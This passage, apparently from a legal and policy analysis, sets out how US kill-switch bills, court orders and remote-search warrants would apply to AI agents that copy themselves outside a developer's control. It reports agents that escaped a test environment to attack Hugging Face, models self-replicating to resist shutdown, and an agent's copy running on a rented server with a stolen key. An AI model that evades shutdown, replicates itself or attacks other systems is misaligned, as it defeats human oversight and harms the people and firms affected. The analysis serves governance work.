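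The Act doesn't mention copies outside the developer's control. If a model gained unauthorised access to its own weights, that would count as a loss of control, and the department could order a shutdown. But the order would go to the developer, which can switch off its own service but not a copy on someone else's server. Whoever ran the copy would be outside the Act unless they sold access to the model and earned $500 million from it. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises the objection that a model might copy itself across the internet to resist shutdown, and the Act has no remedy if that succeeds.

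It would also do little about the purchasing agent's copy, because a developer can't switch off an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. And an order against one developer wouldn't stop an agent program that switches to another model, as the law professor Thinh Nguyen points out in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*.

The Act could still be useful inside a developer's own systems, because a developer that expects an audit has more reason to keep an accurate inventory. Such an inventory might have helped OpenAI find the model version it overlooked in July.

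The exception for testing is a more serious weakness. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could argue that the Act wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face attack, because it began during a test. The attack arguably wasn't red-teaming, since the Act defines that as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. But "other structured testing" has no such definition, so Congress would do better to specify that the exception ends when a system leaves the test environment. Ted Lieu nevertheless cited AI models' hacks of other companies as a reason to pass the bill quickly, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). The version on his website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack.

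### Other bills, and where they stand

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States. Companies, not the government, would decide when to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and Senator Rand Paul blocked it (News, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Paul feared that a broad requirement would extend to ordinary uses, such as software that analyses prescriptions. The House bill's thresholds address much of this concern, though they could still cover a large software company that builds its products on someone else's model.

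WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes two other approaches. The Frontier Act, introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Stop Rogue AI Act, announced in September, would have the government's standards institute develop ways to find agents, identify their builders and monitor them. Of these proposals, only the Stop Rogue AI Act deals directly with finding agents, which is the firm's main problem with an unregistered copy.

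None of these bills was close to becoming law in mid-September. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that there was no timetable for a vote, and the House was about to leave until after the November elections. Semafor described a proposal by Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz said it would address catastrophic biological and nuclear risks. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

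In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" before they began training a very large model. This meant being able to stop the training, as well as the model and any modified versions that the developer controlled. The requirement therefore excluded copies outside the developer's control.

SB 1047 would also have required cloud companies with large computing clusters to be able to shut down a customer's models if the customer rented enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. This would have put a shutdown control where a moved agent runs, which the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't do. But a copy that needs only one rented processor would have been far below the threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when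 smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Small open-weight models have since copied themselves in replication tests, which supports his point.

Courts can also act under existing law. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other alleged cyberattacks, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. If the state wins, developers may have to improve their controls even without a kill-switch law.

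### Court orders over domains and servers

A court can't fine or imprison a program for disobeying an order, so the order has to bind someone who controls what the program needs. Microsoft obtained an order against the Waledac botnet's domains by suing its unknown operators as "John Does".

American judges can issue a temporary restraining order without first notifying the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The order normally lasts up to 14 days, and can be extended once, before the court has to hold a hearing. The Justice Department can seek similar orders to stop continuing fraud or illegal interception of communications, as it did against the Coreflood and GameOver Zeus botnets.

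The firm in the purchasing example could likewise sue whoever controls the copy and ask for an order requiring the cloud provider to identify the customer and suspend the server. The provider would then have a reason to cut off a paying customer and would not have to judge which side was telling the truth. But the case might cost more than the $5,000 in the wallet, and the copy could set up a replacement elsewhere while lawyers were preparing the case.

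### Searching infected machines

US investigators who have seized a domain usually still need the computer owner's consent or a warrant to change anything on an infected machine. Until 2016, a judge could generally issue a warrant only for property in the judge's own district, even though a botnet may have machines in all 94 federal districts.

An amendment to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, in effect since 1 December 2016, lets one judge authorise remote searches outside the judge's district if someone has used technology to hide the computer's location, or if investigators are looking into criminal damage to computers in at least five districts. Investigators must make reasonable efforts to notify the people whose machines they search, but may do so afterwards.

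The FBI used the new rule against the Kelihos botnet in 2017. In 2021 it removed hackers' access tools from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange email servers, mostly without telling the owners first. It left the owners to fix the underlying weakness and remove any other malware.

The rule fits AI agents less well. An agent that has broken into thousands of machines looks like a botnet, but the relevant offences require a person to have acted intentionally. If nobody intended the agent to break in, investigators may struggle to show a judge which crime they are investigating. If the agent rented its server, nobody has damaged that computer, and the police would need an ordinary warrant or the provider's cooperation.

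### Objections and replies

Privacy groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, along with Senator Ron Wyden, opposed the amendment because a single warrant could let the government hack thousands of people, most of them victims. They also feared that investigators would take their requests to the most sympathetic judge. The Justice Department replied that the amendment changed only which judge could hear a request. It said that investigators still had to show probable cause and describe what they were looking for, and that asking dozens of judges to approve the same search wouldn't protect anyone's privacy.

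This reply is fairly convincing for a bot that investigators can describe exactly and remove with a single command. It is weaker for an agent's copy, because investigators might have to read the owner's files to tell the copy from legitimate software. A judge could limit the search to one distinctive item, such as the firm's stolen signing key, and forbid investigators from copying anything else, but they would miss any copy that had discarded the key.

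The objection about jurisdiction is that a computer in a hidden location may be abroad, where an American warrant has no force and the government may regard the search as a violation of its sovereignty. The Justice Department argued that investigators can't ask a foreign government for permission when they don't know which government to ask. That is a reasonable answer when the location is hidden, but a server's network address often identifies its provider and country, and investigators can then ask that country's government.

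A formal request to another country for legal assistance can take months, while agents in tests have copied themselves in under an hour. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which the United States and most European countries have joined, requires each member to keep a 24-hour contact point. Members can ask one another to preserve computer data quickly, but this doesn't stop a copy of an agent from running.

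Countries can act faster if they prepare together and each uses its own powers at home. In January 2025 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed the malware PlugX from about 4,258 American computers. French police and the security company Sekoia had found a way to make the program delete itself, and American judges authorised using that method on machines in the United States. The first warrant was issued in August 2024, so even a well-prepared operation against a program with a working delete command took about five months.
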